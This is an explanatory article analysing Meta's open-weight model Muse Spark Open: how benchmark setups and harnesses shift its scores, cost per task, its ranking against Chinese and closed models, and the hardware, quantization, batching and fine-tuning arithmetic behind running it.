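Suppose a model always solves 50 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, never solves 9, and has a 60 percent chance on each attempt at the remaining 30. On average it solves 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 68 tasks, which happens to give Muse Spark Open's score of 76.4 percent. The same model can get very different scores from other setups:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
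| One attempt per task, high effort | 68 | 76.4% |
| Lower effort, which cuts the 60 percent chance to 40 | 62 | 69.7% |
| High effort, in a harness that stops slow commands and so makes 5 of the easy tasks impossible | 63 | 70.8% |
| High effort, five attempts per task, counting any success | 79.7 | 89.5% |

Pass@1 is a model's chance of success on a single attempt, while pass@5 measures how well it could do if someone checked all five attempts and kept the best one. Averaging the results of five benchmark runs still gives pass@1, but with less noise. Meta did this for Muse Spark 1.2, according to DataNorth. Meta's April methodology used pass@5 for one visual test, ZeroBench, because that test's leaderboard does.

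Real differences between setups are smaller than in this example, but they can still change a ranking. Agentpedia points out that Muse Spark 1.2's published Terminal-Bench score of 82.9 percent is for the model used together with Muse Code. Artificial Analysis got 80 percent for the same model in its own test. In the October table, 82.9 percent would have ranked above Qwen3.8 and 80 percent below it.

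This makes the open model's 76.4 harder to interpret. It is 6.5 points below its parent's score with Muse Code but only 3.6 below the parent's score as measured by Artificial Analysis. A different harness may explain part of the drop, if Meta used one to test the open model. A developer who plans to use Muse Code might reasonably expect results better than 76.4, and the choice of harness probably matters more to that developer than a difference of a point or two between models.

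The choice of harness affects rivals' scores too. Aleinikov reports that Meta ran the competing models in its own harness, and that Z.ai and Moonshot claim higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models, GLM and Kimi, than Meta's table shows. The Chinese models' lead might therefore be larger if each model ran in the harness that suits it best. A shared harness is a better test of the models themselves, but only if it suits them about equally well, and Meta has had more opportunity to adapt its model to its own tools.

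According to Agentpedia, Meta's August charts instead used competitors' self-reported results where available, so nearly every bar combined a different model with a different harness. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, for example, scored 86.7 percent on Terminal-Bench and 65.0 percent on DeepSWE. These figures show what customers can get from each product, but not how much of the difference between products comes from the model.

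The computer used for a test also affects the results. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta allowed each Terminal-Bench task up to 6 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. GodelNumbering, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, considers the results disqualified because every task comes with its own limits. According to the commenter, none of the 89 tasks allows 6 cores, and only 8 tasks allow 8 gigabytes of memory.

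The objection is valid for the official leaderboard, since other entrants had to keep to the limits. But the effect on the score is probably modest, because extra cores help an agent compile a large program before time runs out but don't help if it has misunderstood the task. The objection also applies to the July test of 1.1, so it doesn't show that Meta used the same settings for the open model.

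### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis tests models itself, so its Intelligence Index is less affected by a company's choice of harness or favourable benchmarks. On 16 October, Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the index at "xhigh", a very high effort setting. According to 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models with 46. GLM 5.3 scored 45, Ant Group's new Ling-3.1-flash scored 41, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied with Muse Spark Open at 39.

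The index is a weighted average. In version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes, four categories count for a quarter each:

index = (knowledge work + coding + science + general) / 4

Nine tests feed into these categories. Coding counts for a quarter of the index, so a model that scores 8 points lower on coding and the same elsewhere loses only 2 points overall. This makes the index more useful for choosing a general-purpose model than a coding agent. The tests are also mostly in English and mostly about text. Muse Spark Open's ability to listen to recordings doesn't raise its score, because Artificial Analysis tests speech separately.

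Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as models get better at them, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that the closed Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at its September launch. The same model scores 37 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, which uses a later version of the index with harder tests.

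Muse Spark Open isn't better than 1.3, even though it scored 39 and 1.3 scored 37, because the scores come from different versions of the index. On the October version, where Muse Spark Open scored 39, its parent 1.2 scored about 40, and 1.3 is an improvement on 1.2. Index scores are only comparable within the same version, and it is safest to take them from a single chart.

A single average also hides how a model fails. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. In August, the closed Muse Spark 1.2 answered 38 percent of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 28 percent, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 28 percent of the time instead of declining or answering only in part. In the July results, Kimi K3 answered 46 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51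 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Out of 1,000 such questions, Muse Spark 1.2 would get 380 right and about 174 wrong, while Kimi K3 would get 460 right and about 275 wrong. Meta's model could be the better choice for an unattended agent despite its lower accuracy, because such an agent may take twenty further steps based on a false fact. The safety training may have changed these rates in the open model, most likely by making it decline to answer more often.

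### Cost per task

The figures of $0.84, $2.01 and $2.00 come from Artificial Analysis, and Aleinikov sets them side by side. The firm runs its index, adds up what the tokens cost at the provider's prices, and works out an average per task:

cost per task = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) / number of tasks

Aleinikov points out that GLM 5.3 costs almost the same per token as Muse Spark Open. Meta's model costs less to run because it writes about half as many tokens. One reason may be the penalty on long thinking that Meta used for the April model, if Meta kept it for later versions.

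The dollar amounts depend heavily on the tasks. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, $0.86 in August and $2.00 by October. Muse Spark 1.2 cost $0.40 in August, less than half the $0.84 that Muse Spark Open cost in October, although the usual price per token was the same. Muse Spark 1.3, also at that price, cost $2.39 on the harder tests in use by late November. Anyone who budgets $0.84 for each of their own tasks may therefore spend several times more or less than that.

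The cost ratio between the models is more dependable. Kimi K3 cost 2.2 times as much as Muse Spark 1.2 in August, and 2.4 times as much as Muse Spark Open in October. Meta's model probably costs around half as much as Kimi K3 for the same work, or a little less.

Whether Muse Spark Open is the better value depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a company gives every task to Muse Spark Open first and uses GLM 5.3 only when the result fails an automatic check. If Muse Spark Open succeeds with probability p, the average cost per task is $0.84 + (1 − p) × $2.01. That is less than the $2.01 cost of using GLM 5.3 alone whenever p is above 42 percent. At 75 percent, the average is $1.34, a third less.

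This works well for a bug fix with good tests, but badly for a market analysis, which a person has to read to judge its quality. Ten minutes of an employee's time costs more than the $1.17 that the cheaper model saves, so even a slightly higher success rate would justify paying for GLM 5.3.

These figures don't apply to people who run the model on their own machines. They pay for hardware and electricity whether or not the model is in use, so a model that writes fewer tokens mainly saves them time.

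### The most capable American open-weight model

The title of Meta's announcement calls Muse Spark Open "The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date". On the day of its release, 15 October, this was true by a wide margin. Muse Spark Open scored 39 points on Artificial Analysis' index, while NVIDIA's new Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Artificial Analysis (2026) named as the American leader that same day, scored 26. NVIDIA had held the American lead for months. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) ranked Nemotron 3 Ultra first among American open-weight models on 31 May, with 48 points, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B with 39. Those scores are from an older index, so Gemma's 39 is not equivalent to Muse Spark Open's.

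The claim holds only among US models. At least five Chinese models already available to download had higher scores, and Meta's own benchmark table shows that two of them were better at coding. The national ranking matters to Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, because he expects most of the world's AI to run on open models and thinks these should come from the United States, 凤凰网科技 reports. He also said that Meta doesn't usually release its most powerful models openly, for safety and capability reasons.

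Lambert, who follows open models closely, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in an assessment published on 17 October. He placed it somewhere above GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. In his view, the release roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He described American open models as now "behind but relevant", after being largely irrelevant to people who needed the best performance.

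The index scores support him, and he may even have been cautious. Meta's release cut the gap between the best American open-weight model and GLM 5.3 by about two thirds, from 19 points to 6. The gap with MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from 20 points to 7.

Lambert also compares the model with its parent, Muse Spark 1.2, and finds that it lost only one point on the index. The comparison responds to a suspicion that the safety training had "broken" the model, which arose because it came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and did worse. One point is a small sacrifice if the training works, but the index averages over many subjects, so the loss could be bigger in one of them.

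He expects the model to find plenty of users despite Chinese competition, because Western open-weight models tend to be adopted much more widely than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. His main doubt is about the licence. He also notes that the field had become crowded. Two other Western companies, Reflection and Mistral, announced models in the same week but had not yet released the weights. Mistral Large 4 had an index score of 38, one point below Meta's model.

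Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model for at most 47 days. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and two days later *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models. Meta's title is still correct as a statement about October because it says "to date".

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has also taken the overall lead among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among all models, open or closed, when Moonshot announced it on 23 October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Most comparisons with Muse Spark Open still use its predecessor, Kimi K3.

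### How many days behind

Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in days instead of points. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate index meant for comparing models over long periods on one scale. For an open-weight model with score s, the lag on date D is

lag = D − d(s)

where d(s) is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored s or higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

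| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. By this measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one and six months behind the closed models.

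Days are easier to understand than index points, but a released model's lag grows by one day every day, even if no closed model improves. A small difference in score can also change the lag a lot. If Ergo had scored slightly higher than Fable 5, Raschka would have had to compare it with a later closed model, and its lag could have been weeks or months shorter. He also counts only models the public could use, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

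Epoch AI, a research group, gets a similar result with its own index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka doesn't give a score for Muse Spark Open, only for other models. If Ergo leads all American open-weight models with his figure of 323, Muse Spark Open can't have scored higher. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 by 9 June, so Meta's model was at least 128 days behind it when its weights came out on 15 October.

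The real figure is probably higher. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, so a closed model had reached its level around April. Muse Spark Open scores below Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index. If the Progress Index ranks them in the same order, a closed model had also reached Muse Spark Open's level by around April, so Muse Spark Open was about six months or more behind at release. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* is consistent with this, since Muse Spark Open is not among the four highest-scoring large open models it names on the Progress Index (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3).

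## The hardware needed to run the model and the speed it reaches

Muse Spark Open needs enough memory for all 816 billion of its parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. In a 4-bit format, the weights take up about 493 GB. Two Mac Studios, which cost about $44,600 together, can hold them and generate about 25 tokens per second for one user. Data centres can generate many more tokens per second in total with the same weights because they process many users' tokens together.

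### Memory for 816 billion parameters, arithmetic for 42 billion

At about two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 84 billion operations. A dense model of the same size would need 1.6 trillion. Modern graphics processors (GPUs) do hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so for a single user arithmetic is rarely what limits the speed of writing. The processor also has to fetch every active parameter from memory for every token it writes, and that takes longer. This sets an upper limit:

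tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip has a memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s, which is how much data its processor can read per second. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) includes tests of Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters of one byte each. The processor has to read all 128 GB for each token, so the model can't exceed 9.4 tokens per second on that machine. Muse Spark Open has six times as many parameters but uses only a third as many for each token. At one byte per parameter, its limit would be about 29 tokens per second if the machine had the 816 GB of memory needed to hold it.

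The BF16 weights take up 1,632 GB, or about 1.5 TB in software that counts a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

### How 4-bit weights work and what they lose

Quantization means storing parameters in fewer bits. According to NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta produced a quantized version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's newest processors can calculate with directly.

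Four bits can represent only 16 values. NVFP4 uses 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Model weights are usually much smaller than this, so every block of 16 weights shares a scale, and the processor multiplies each stored value by it. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. With a scale of 0.02, it becomes exactly 6. The other weights move to the nearest available value:

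| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored value | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 0.090 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0.045 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.04 |
| −0.013 | −0.65 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.003 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The blocks are small because one large weight reduces the precision of the other weights in its block. If the largest weight were 1.2 instead of 0.12, the scale would be 0.2, and every weight below 0.05 in magnitude would round to zero.

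Each scale takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per weight, so the format needs 4.5 bits per weight. For 816 billion weights that makes 459 GB, but Apple gives the actual size as about 493 GB. The extra 34 GB probably means that some weights are still in BF16, where each takes 1.44 bytes more. Dividing 34 GB by 1.44 bytes gives about 24 billion weights, roughly the number outside the experts. Most likely, the experts are in 4 bits and nearly everything else, including attention, is in 16. This is common practice because the experts account for almost all of the size and errors in attention affect every token. A list of the tables in the file would show whether this is correct.

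The best evidence on how much NVFP4 reduces quality comes from a different model, DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's 2025 post introducing the format reports that converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 lowered its scores by a percentage point or less on most of the benchmarks tested and raised one slightly. Comparable figures for Muse Spark Open are hard to find. The two models have similar proportions, so a similarly small loss is a reasonable guess, but NVIDIA has an interest in the format and most of those benchmarks require only a single answer. Agents are more sensitive to small losses because they must take many correct actions in a row. If quantization lowered the chance of a correct action from 99 to 98.8 percent, hardly any short test would detect it, but the chance of 48 correct actions in a row would fall from 62 to 56 percent.

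Unsloth offers the model in GGUF, a file format for llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers as well as servers. Its page is labeled "imatrix", a quantization method that runs sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, then rounds those more carefully. At 2.5 bits per weight, the model would shrink to 255 GB and fit easily on one 512 GB Mac. Quality usually drops quickly below 4 bits, though, so such a version is worth testing against the 4-bit one before using it for programming.

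### Machines with enough memory

Hugging Face gives two example setups for data centres: four servers with eight NVIDIA H200 processors each for BF16, and one server with eight of the newer B200s for NVFP4. Two of the H200 servers could hold the BF16 weights, and the other two provide room for the KV caches of many users.

One H200 server could also hold the NVFP4 weights. But the H200 can't calculate with 4-bit numbers directly and has to convert them to a wider format first, so using NVFP4 would save memory without making the arithmetic faster.

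Intel has announced support for the model on its Xeon processors and its upcoming D-series graphics cards. *Four Intel GPUs host Meta's Muse Spark* (Peddie, 2026) reports that four of these cards have a total of 640 GB of memory and fit in an air-cooled server, but that their performance and availability still need independent confirmation.

The last column of the table estimates how many tokens fit in the cache, based on the memory left after loading the weights and a cache entry of 254 KB per token. The real capacity is somewhat lower because the software also needs working memory.

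| Setup | Format | Total memory | Left after the weights | Tokens of context that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H200 processors in four servers | BF16 | 4,512 GB | 2,880 GB | 11 million |
| 8 B200 processors in one server | NVFP4 | about 1,440 GB | about 950 GB | 3.7 million |
| Two Mac Studios with 512 GB, or four with 256 GB | NVFP4 | 1,024 GB | 531 GB | 2.1 million |
| Four Intel D-series cards | NVFP4 | 640 GB | 147 GB | 580,000 |

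Only the Intel setup is too small for a full million-token context.

### Two Mac Studios or four

Meta says the model is the first "in its class" to run on a desktop, using two M5 Ultra Mac Studios. Whether it is the first depends on how one defines the class, since Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes running the larger Kimi K2 at 25 tokens per second on four Macs of the previous generation.

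Macs suit large models because the processor and graphics share one pool of memory, which can be far bigger than a graphics card's. In Apple's tests, which used an 8,192-token prompt and 128 tokens of output, two M5 Ultra machines with 512 GB each wrote 24.99 tokens per second, and four with 256 GB each wrote 36.73. Both speeds are much faster than people read. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) reports that doubling the number of machines also shortened the wait for the first token considerably.

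The 512 GB version of the M5 Ultra Mac Studio went on sale on 28 October, thirteen days after Meta published the weights, at a starting price of $22,299 in the United States (MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026)). AppleInsider's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra 512GB RAM upgrade costs $15,500 on its own* (2026) described it that day as a pre-order, so the first buyers had to wait a little longer. With the largest drive, the price rises to $29,799, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. TechRadar also calculates that the memory upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade did on the M3 Ultra in 2025.

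Two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB (Pandey, 2026, *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*). Four of them therefore cost less than the $44,598 pair of 512 GB machines that Meta recommends, have the same total memory, and run the model 47 percent faster, but they need more cables, space and electricity. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for one M5 Ultra running smaller models, so four might draw up to 1,200 watts, which a household socket can supply. For someone who wants only this model, the four smaller machines look like the better purchase. A single 512 GB machine is more useful to someone who also runs medium-sized models, since those fit on it without a cluster.

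### Why the Macs don't reach 100 tokens per second

If all 42 billion active parameters took 4.5 bits each, generating each token would mean reading about 24 GB of memory. Two machines can together read 2.4 TB per second, which would limit them to about 100 tokens per second. They reached a quarter of that, or about 25 tokens per second.

The mixed precision probably explains a large part of the gap. About 25 billion of the active parameters are in experts and take 14 GB at 4.5 bits each. If the other 17 billion are in BF16, they take 34 GB. The total is then 48 GB per token instead of 24, which limits two machines to 50 tokens per second.

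Much of the rest comes from dividing the work. The simplest way is pipeline parallelism, in which the first Mac runs the first half of the layers and sends the result to the second, which runs the other half. Apple says this method needs only minimal changes to the code. But a model can't start on its next token before it has finished the current one, so with a single user one Mac is always idle, and the pair is no faster than a single machine despite having twice the memory.

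Tensor parallelism keeps both Macs busy by splitting every table of weights in two, so each Mac reads only half of the weights. Suppose a layer has to compute 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 21 for one entry of its output. The first Mac holds the weights 3 and 1 and gets 10, the second holds 5 and 2 and gets 11, and they exchange and add these partial results. But they have to do this about twice in every layer, once after attention and once after the experts, and neither can continue until it has the other's results. If the model has 62 layers, as the size of its cache suggests, each token requires about 124 exchanges.

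The amount of data in each exchange is small, so the delay before it arrives matters more than the capacity of the cable. Apple reduces this delay with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one computer read or write another's memory without going through the usual networking software. Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that RDMA over a Thunderbolt 5 cable cut the delay between Macs from 300 microseconds to less than 50. With 124 exchanges per token, the total delay falls from 37 milliseconds per token to about 6. In the Kimi K2 example from Creative Strategies, switching from a standard connection to RDMA raised the speed from 5 tokens per second to 25. Apple's machine learning framework, MLX, uses the company's JACCL library to send data between the machines and combine their results, so programmers don't have to handle the transfers themselves.

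Apple's two speeds allow a rough estimate of how much time goes to work that more machines can share. Let w be the time one machine would need for that work, c the time per token that stays the same however many machines there are, and n the number of machines:

time per token = w/n + c

Two machines took 40.0 milliseconds per token and four took 27.2. Solving for the two unknowns gives w = 51 milliseconds for the work divided among the machines and c = 14 milliseconds for the time that adding machines doesn't reduce. An M5 Ultra can read at most 61 GB in 51 milliseconds. This fits the estimate of 48 GB, plus 2 GB for the cache, if the chip reaches about four fifths of its theoretical bandwidth, which is realistic. It fits the estimate of 24 GB much less well. Exchanges between machines might account for about 6 of the 14 milliseconds. The rest is presumably spent on starting many small calculations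 and on steps that every machine repeats in full.

By this estimate, eight Macs would reach about 48 tokens per second, and adding more would never raise the speed above 70. But the formula has two unknowns and was fitted to only two measurements, so those measurements can't test it. Exchanging data among eight machines would also probably take longer than between two, so the real gain from adding machines is likely to be smaller.

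Meta's statement that two Macs "behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory" is generous, because each chip reads the other Mac's memory much more slowly than its own. It reads its own at 1.2 TB/s. It can read the other's at about 10 GB/s, which is 120 times slower, over a Thunderbolt 5 cable that normally carries 80 gigabits per second. The arrangement works because the machines exchange only short lists of results and don't need to send the weights.

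### What a five-second test leaves out

At 24.99 tokens per second, writing 128 tokens takes about five seconds. An agent may work for hours, and its context keeps growing.

A model handles a request in two phases, as Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. In the prefill phase, it reads the prompt and builds the cache. It can process many prompt tokens at once, reading each weight once for all of them, so arithmetic limits the speed. In the decode phase, it writes one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. A machine can be fast at one phase and slow at the other. EXO Labs, a company that makes software for clusters of this kind, connected an older Mac to an NVIDIA desktop computer with faster arithmetic but slower memory, and got 2.8 times the performance on a small model with an 8,192-token prompt.

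The M5 Ultra improved most on prefill. Apple says it delivers the first token up to 4.6 times sooner than the M3 Ultra and writes 1.6 times faster. Those comparisons use smaller models that fit on one machine. For Muse Spark Open, prefill takes at least 84 billion operations per token. If two Macs together managed 100 trillion useful operations per second, an illustrative assumption, they would read 8,192 tokens in 7 seconds, 65,536 tokens in 55 seconds, and a full context in about 15 minutes. Attention would add to these times, and for a full context it could easily more than double the total.

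If the software keeps the cache between an agent's turns, the model only has to process the new tokens each turn. When the agent compacts its history, the text that the cache depends on changes, so the model has to process the full context again. Subagents started on different material also need their full context processed.

Writing also slows down as the context grows, because the model has to read the whole cache for each new token. The cache takes up 2 GB at 8,192 tokens, 17 GB at 65,536 and 266 GB at the limit. Since the model also reads 48 GB of weights per token, two Macs could write at most about 8 tokens per second at the end of a full context, or about 21 if three quarters of the layers keep only recent tokens, as in Muse Glimmer. Apple ran its benchmarks at 65,536 tokens as well as 8,192 because agents often need large contexts, and the results at 65,536 are the better guide for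 programming.

Reasoning makes up much of an agent's output. At 25 tokens per second, generating the reasoning alone takes 16 minutes in a 48-turn session with 500 reasoning tokens per turn, and 2.7 hours with 5,000 per turn.

This also affects whether buying the machines can save money. At the usual hosting prices, the shorter session costs about $0.85, nearly all of it for input. Two Macs running nonstop could complete at most 90 such sessions a day, worth about $77, so they would take at least 19 months to pay for themselves, not counting electricity. For a developer who runs ten sessions a day, it would take more than 14 years. The stronger reasons for running the model at home or in an office are that no data leaves the building and no provider can withdraw or change the model.

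### Serving many users at once

A hosting company may have thousands of requests in progress, and it can use batching to advance many of them by one token in a single pass through the model. In a dense model, the processor reads each weight once per pass and uses it for every token in the batch, so with 32 users it reads 1/32 as much weight data per token as it would with one.

Batching saves less at first in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens go to different experts. If routing were random, the chance that none of B tokens uses a given expert would be (1 − 8/256)ᴮ. For 32 tokens this is 0.36, so the batch would use about 64 percent of the experts, or 163 of 256. The table uses the same assumption as before about which weights are in 4 bits.

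| Tokens in the batch | Experts used per layer | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (3%) | 48 GB | 48 GB |
| 8 | 57 (22%) | 134 GB | 17 GB |
| 32 | 163 (64%) | 319 GB | 10 GB |
| 128 | 252 (98%) | 473 GB | 3.7 GB |
| 1,024 | 256 (100%) | 481 GB | 0.5 GB |

In a batch of 32 tokens, the weights read per token fall to about a fifth of what a single token needs, compared with a thirty-second for a dense model. The average expert receives just one token from such a batch, so the processor fetches millions of weights to use them once or twice. Sparse models become more efficient in large batches. From about 128 tokens on, nearly every expert is already in use, so additional tokens require hardly any more reading until arithmetic becomes the limit. The table assumes random routing, but tokens from similar text tend to share experts, so a batch of requests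 about Python probably uses somewhat fewer of them than the table shows.

To match a data centre's cost per token, a small company therefore needs enough simultaneous requests to fill the batches, as well as a good server. A person with two Macs usually has a batch of one, or perhaps four or five when the agent starts subagents.

Hosts assemble bigger batches with expert parallelism, which puts whole experts on different processors. With 64 processors, each could hold 4 of the 256 experts in every layer. When a token reaches a layer, the system sends the token's list of numbers to the processors that hold its eight experts, and they send their results back. Each processor reads only its own experts but uses them for tokens from all 64 processors, so every expert gets a reasonable number of tokens per pass.

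Spreading the experts across processors requires a lot of communication. If each list has about 7,000 entries of 2 bytes, sending one list to eight experts and back moves about 224 KB per layer, or 14 MB per token over 62 layers. Ordinary network cables would have trouble carrying this much data at high speeds. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, the system on which Meta trained the model, connects 72 processors in one rack with much faster links. As in training, the other processors have to wait for those holding popular experts, and hosts can reduce the wait by keeping extra copies of those experts.

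NVIDIA's AI-generated summary of its post gives speeds on this system of up to 50,000 tokens per second per processor and up to 600 per user. The two maxima almost certainly come from different settings. At 600 tokens per second, the system must produce a token every 1.7 milliseconds. Reading 48 GB in that time takes nearly 29 TB/s, which is more than three processors can provide, so a host has to spread each user's work over several processors and keep the batches small. Large batches give the highest total speed per processor, but each user waits longer. The figure of 50,000 may also include input tokens, which take less computation to process. Each host chooses its own balance between total speed and speed per user, which is one reason providers of the same model differ in speed.

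Even at a modest setting of 600 tokens per second, the model would generate 240,000 reasoning tokens in less than 7 minutes, compared with 2.7 hours on a pair of Macs.

### Faster kernels and the 3 percent they add

An inference engine such as SGLang or vLLM usually serves the model. It loads the weights, batches requests and manages the caches. The engine relies on kernels, and engineers traditionally write the most important ones by hand for each type of processor, in languages such as NVIDIA's CUDA.

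Meta released Muse Spark Open with kernels in Helion, a language built into PyTorch. A programmer describes the calculation once, and Helion tests many ways of dividing it up on the hardware and keeps the fastest. PyTorch reports that these kernels run 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as kernels written specifically for NVIDIA's GB300. The same code worked on AMD's MI350 with similar gains per kernel, but the whole model processed only 3 percent more tokens per second there.

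Both figures can be right because the kernels cover a small part of the work. If an operation takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

An overall gain of 3 percent means that the operations took about 6 percent of the time if their average speedup was 2, or about 17 percent if it was 1.2. PyTorch names RoPE, quantization, and RMSNorm among them. RMSNorm rescales each token's list so that its numbers stay in a suitable range. All three take little computation compared with multiplying by the big tables. If the operations took 6 percent of the time, even eliminating that time entirely would make the model only just over 6 percent faster.

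A gain of 3 percent is still worth having for a company with thousands of processors. The bigger benefit may be that the same code runs well on competing hardware, so AMD's customers don't have to wait for someone to rewrite NVIDIA's kernels. PyTorch gives no overall figure for the GB300, and the 3.95 figure doesn't imply that the model will run four times as fast.

Meta also wrote SGLang kernels that it calls megakernels, each of which combines several operations into one program that keeps running. They matter most when a single user wants high speed. If each of 62 layers needs ten ordinary kernels and each kernel takes 3 microseconds to start, the starts alone take 1.9 milliseconds per token, which is longer than the 1.7 milliseconds available at 600 tokens per second. Combining the kernels removes most of those starts and lets intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going to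 memory and back.

### What fine-tuning requires

Developers can permanently change the model's behaviour by training it further on their own examples. Meta has added a definition of Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, PyTorch's free software for large-scale training. According to PyTorch, it supports supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, and reinforcement learning. The hardware required for this training is a serious obstacle.

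Training every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. In a common setup, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for the correction that training computes, 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer uses. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 13 TB for the whole model. Holding this much data would take at least 93 H200 processors, and a realistic setup would use 128 to leave room for the training text and intermediate results.

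Fine-tuning takes relatively little computation. Training on 100 million tokens requires about 6 × 42 billion × 100 million = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. If each of 128 processors manages 200 trillion per second, the run takes about 16 minutes. A developer has to rent that many processors to hold all 816 billion parameters, but needs them only briefly because each token uses just 42 billion.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of the memory that full training needs. It leaves the original table W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, U and V, so that the model uses W + UV. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, U might be 10,000 by 16 and V 16 by 10,000, which gives them 320,000 parameters in total, compared with 100 million in W. Only U and V need the extra 14 bytes per parameter for training. Even if every table had such an addition, training would take little more than the 1.6 TB for the weights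 in BF16, plus working space, and would fit on two servers with eight H200s each. Storing the original weights in 4 bits would reduce the total further, provided the training software supports that for this model.

LoRA works well for teaching a model a format, a style or a company's internal tools, but is less suitable for large changes in ability. The mixture-of-experts design complicates both methods because the average expert receives only one thirty-second of the tokens. With a data set of a million tokens, that is about 31,000 per expert, and some will get far fewer. A cautious developer might therefore leave the experts unchanged and train only the parts that every token uses.

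Reinforcement learning requires running the model quickly as well as training it, because the model has to produce its own attempts. A single training step with 64 programming tasks, eight attempts at each and 24,000 tokens per attempt requires about 12 million tokens of output. A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second in total would take 20 minutes, and two Mac Studios working on one attempt at a time would take almost six days.

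## Where the model is available and what its licence allows

People can download Muse Spark Open or pay one of several companies to run it for them. The Muse Model License lets most developers and businesses use the model without paying Meta. But a company with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, and the licence prohibits some uses. Because of these restrictions, the model is not open source, even though it is open-weight.

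### Downloads and rented machines

Meta distributes the weights through Hugging Face, Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry Models. Users can download the files from Hugging Face and run the model on any machine with enough memory. The catalogue entry *Muse Spark* notes that Meta has gated this download, so users must first log in and accept the licence. This can't stop anyone from copying the files afterwards, but it makes it hard for a company to argue later that it never agreed to the terms. That agreement matters because it is still unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

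The other three are cloud services, where a customer typically rents processors and runs the model in its own account. The customer chooses the number format and the inference engine, and pays by the hour even when the model is idle. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft can use the model this way without buying hardware or sending data to another firm.

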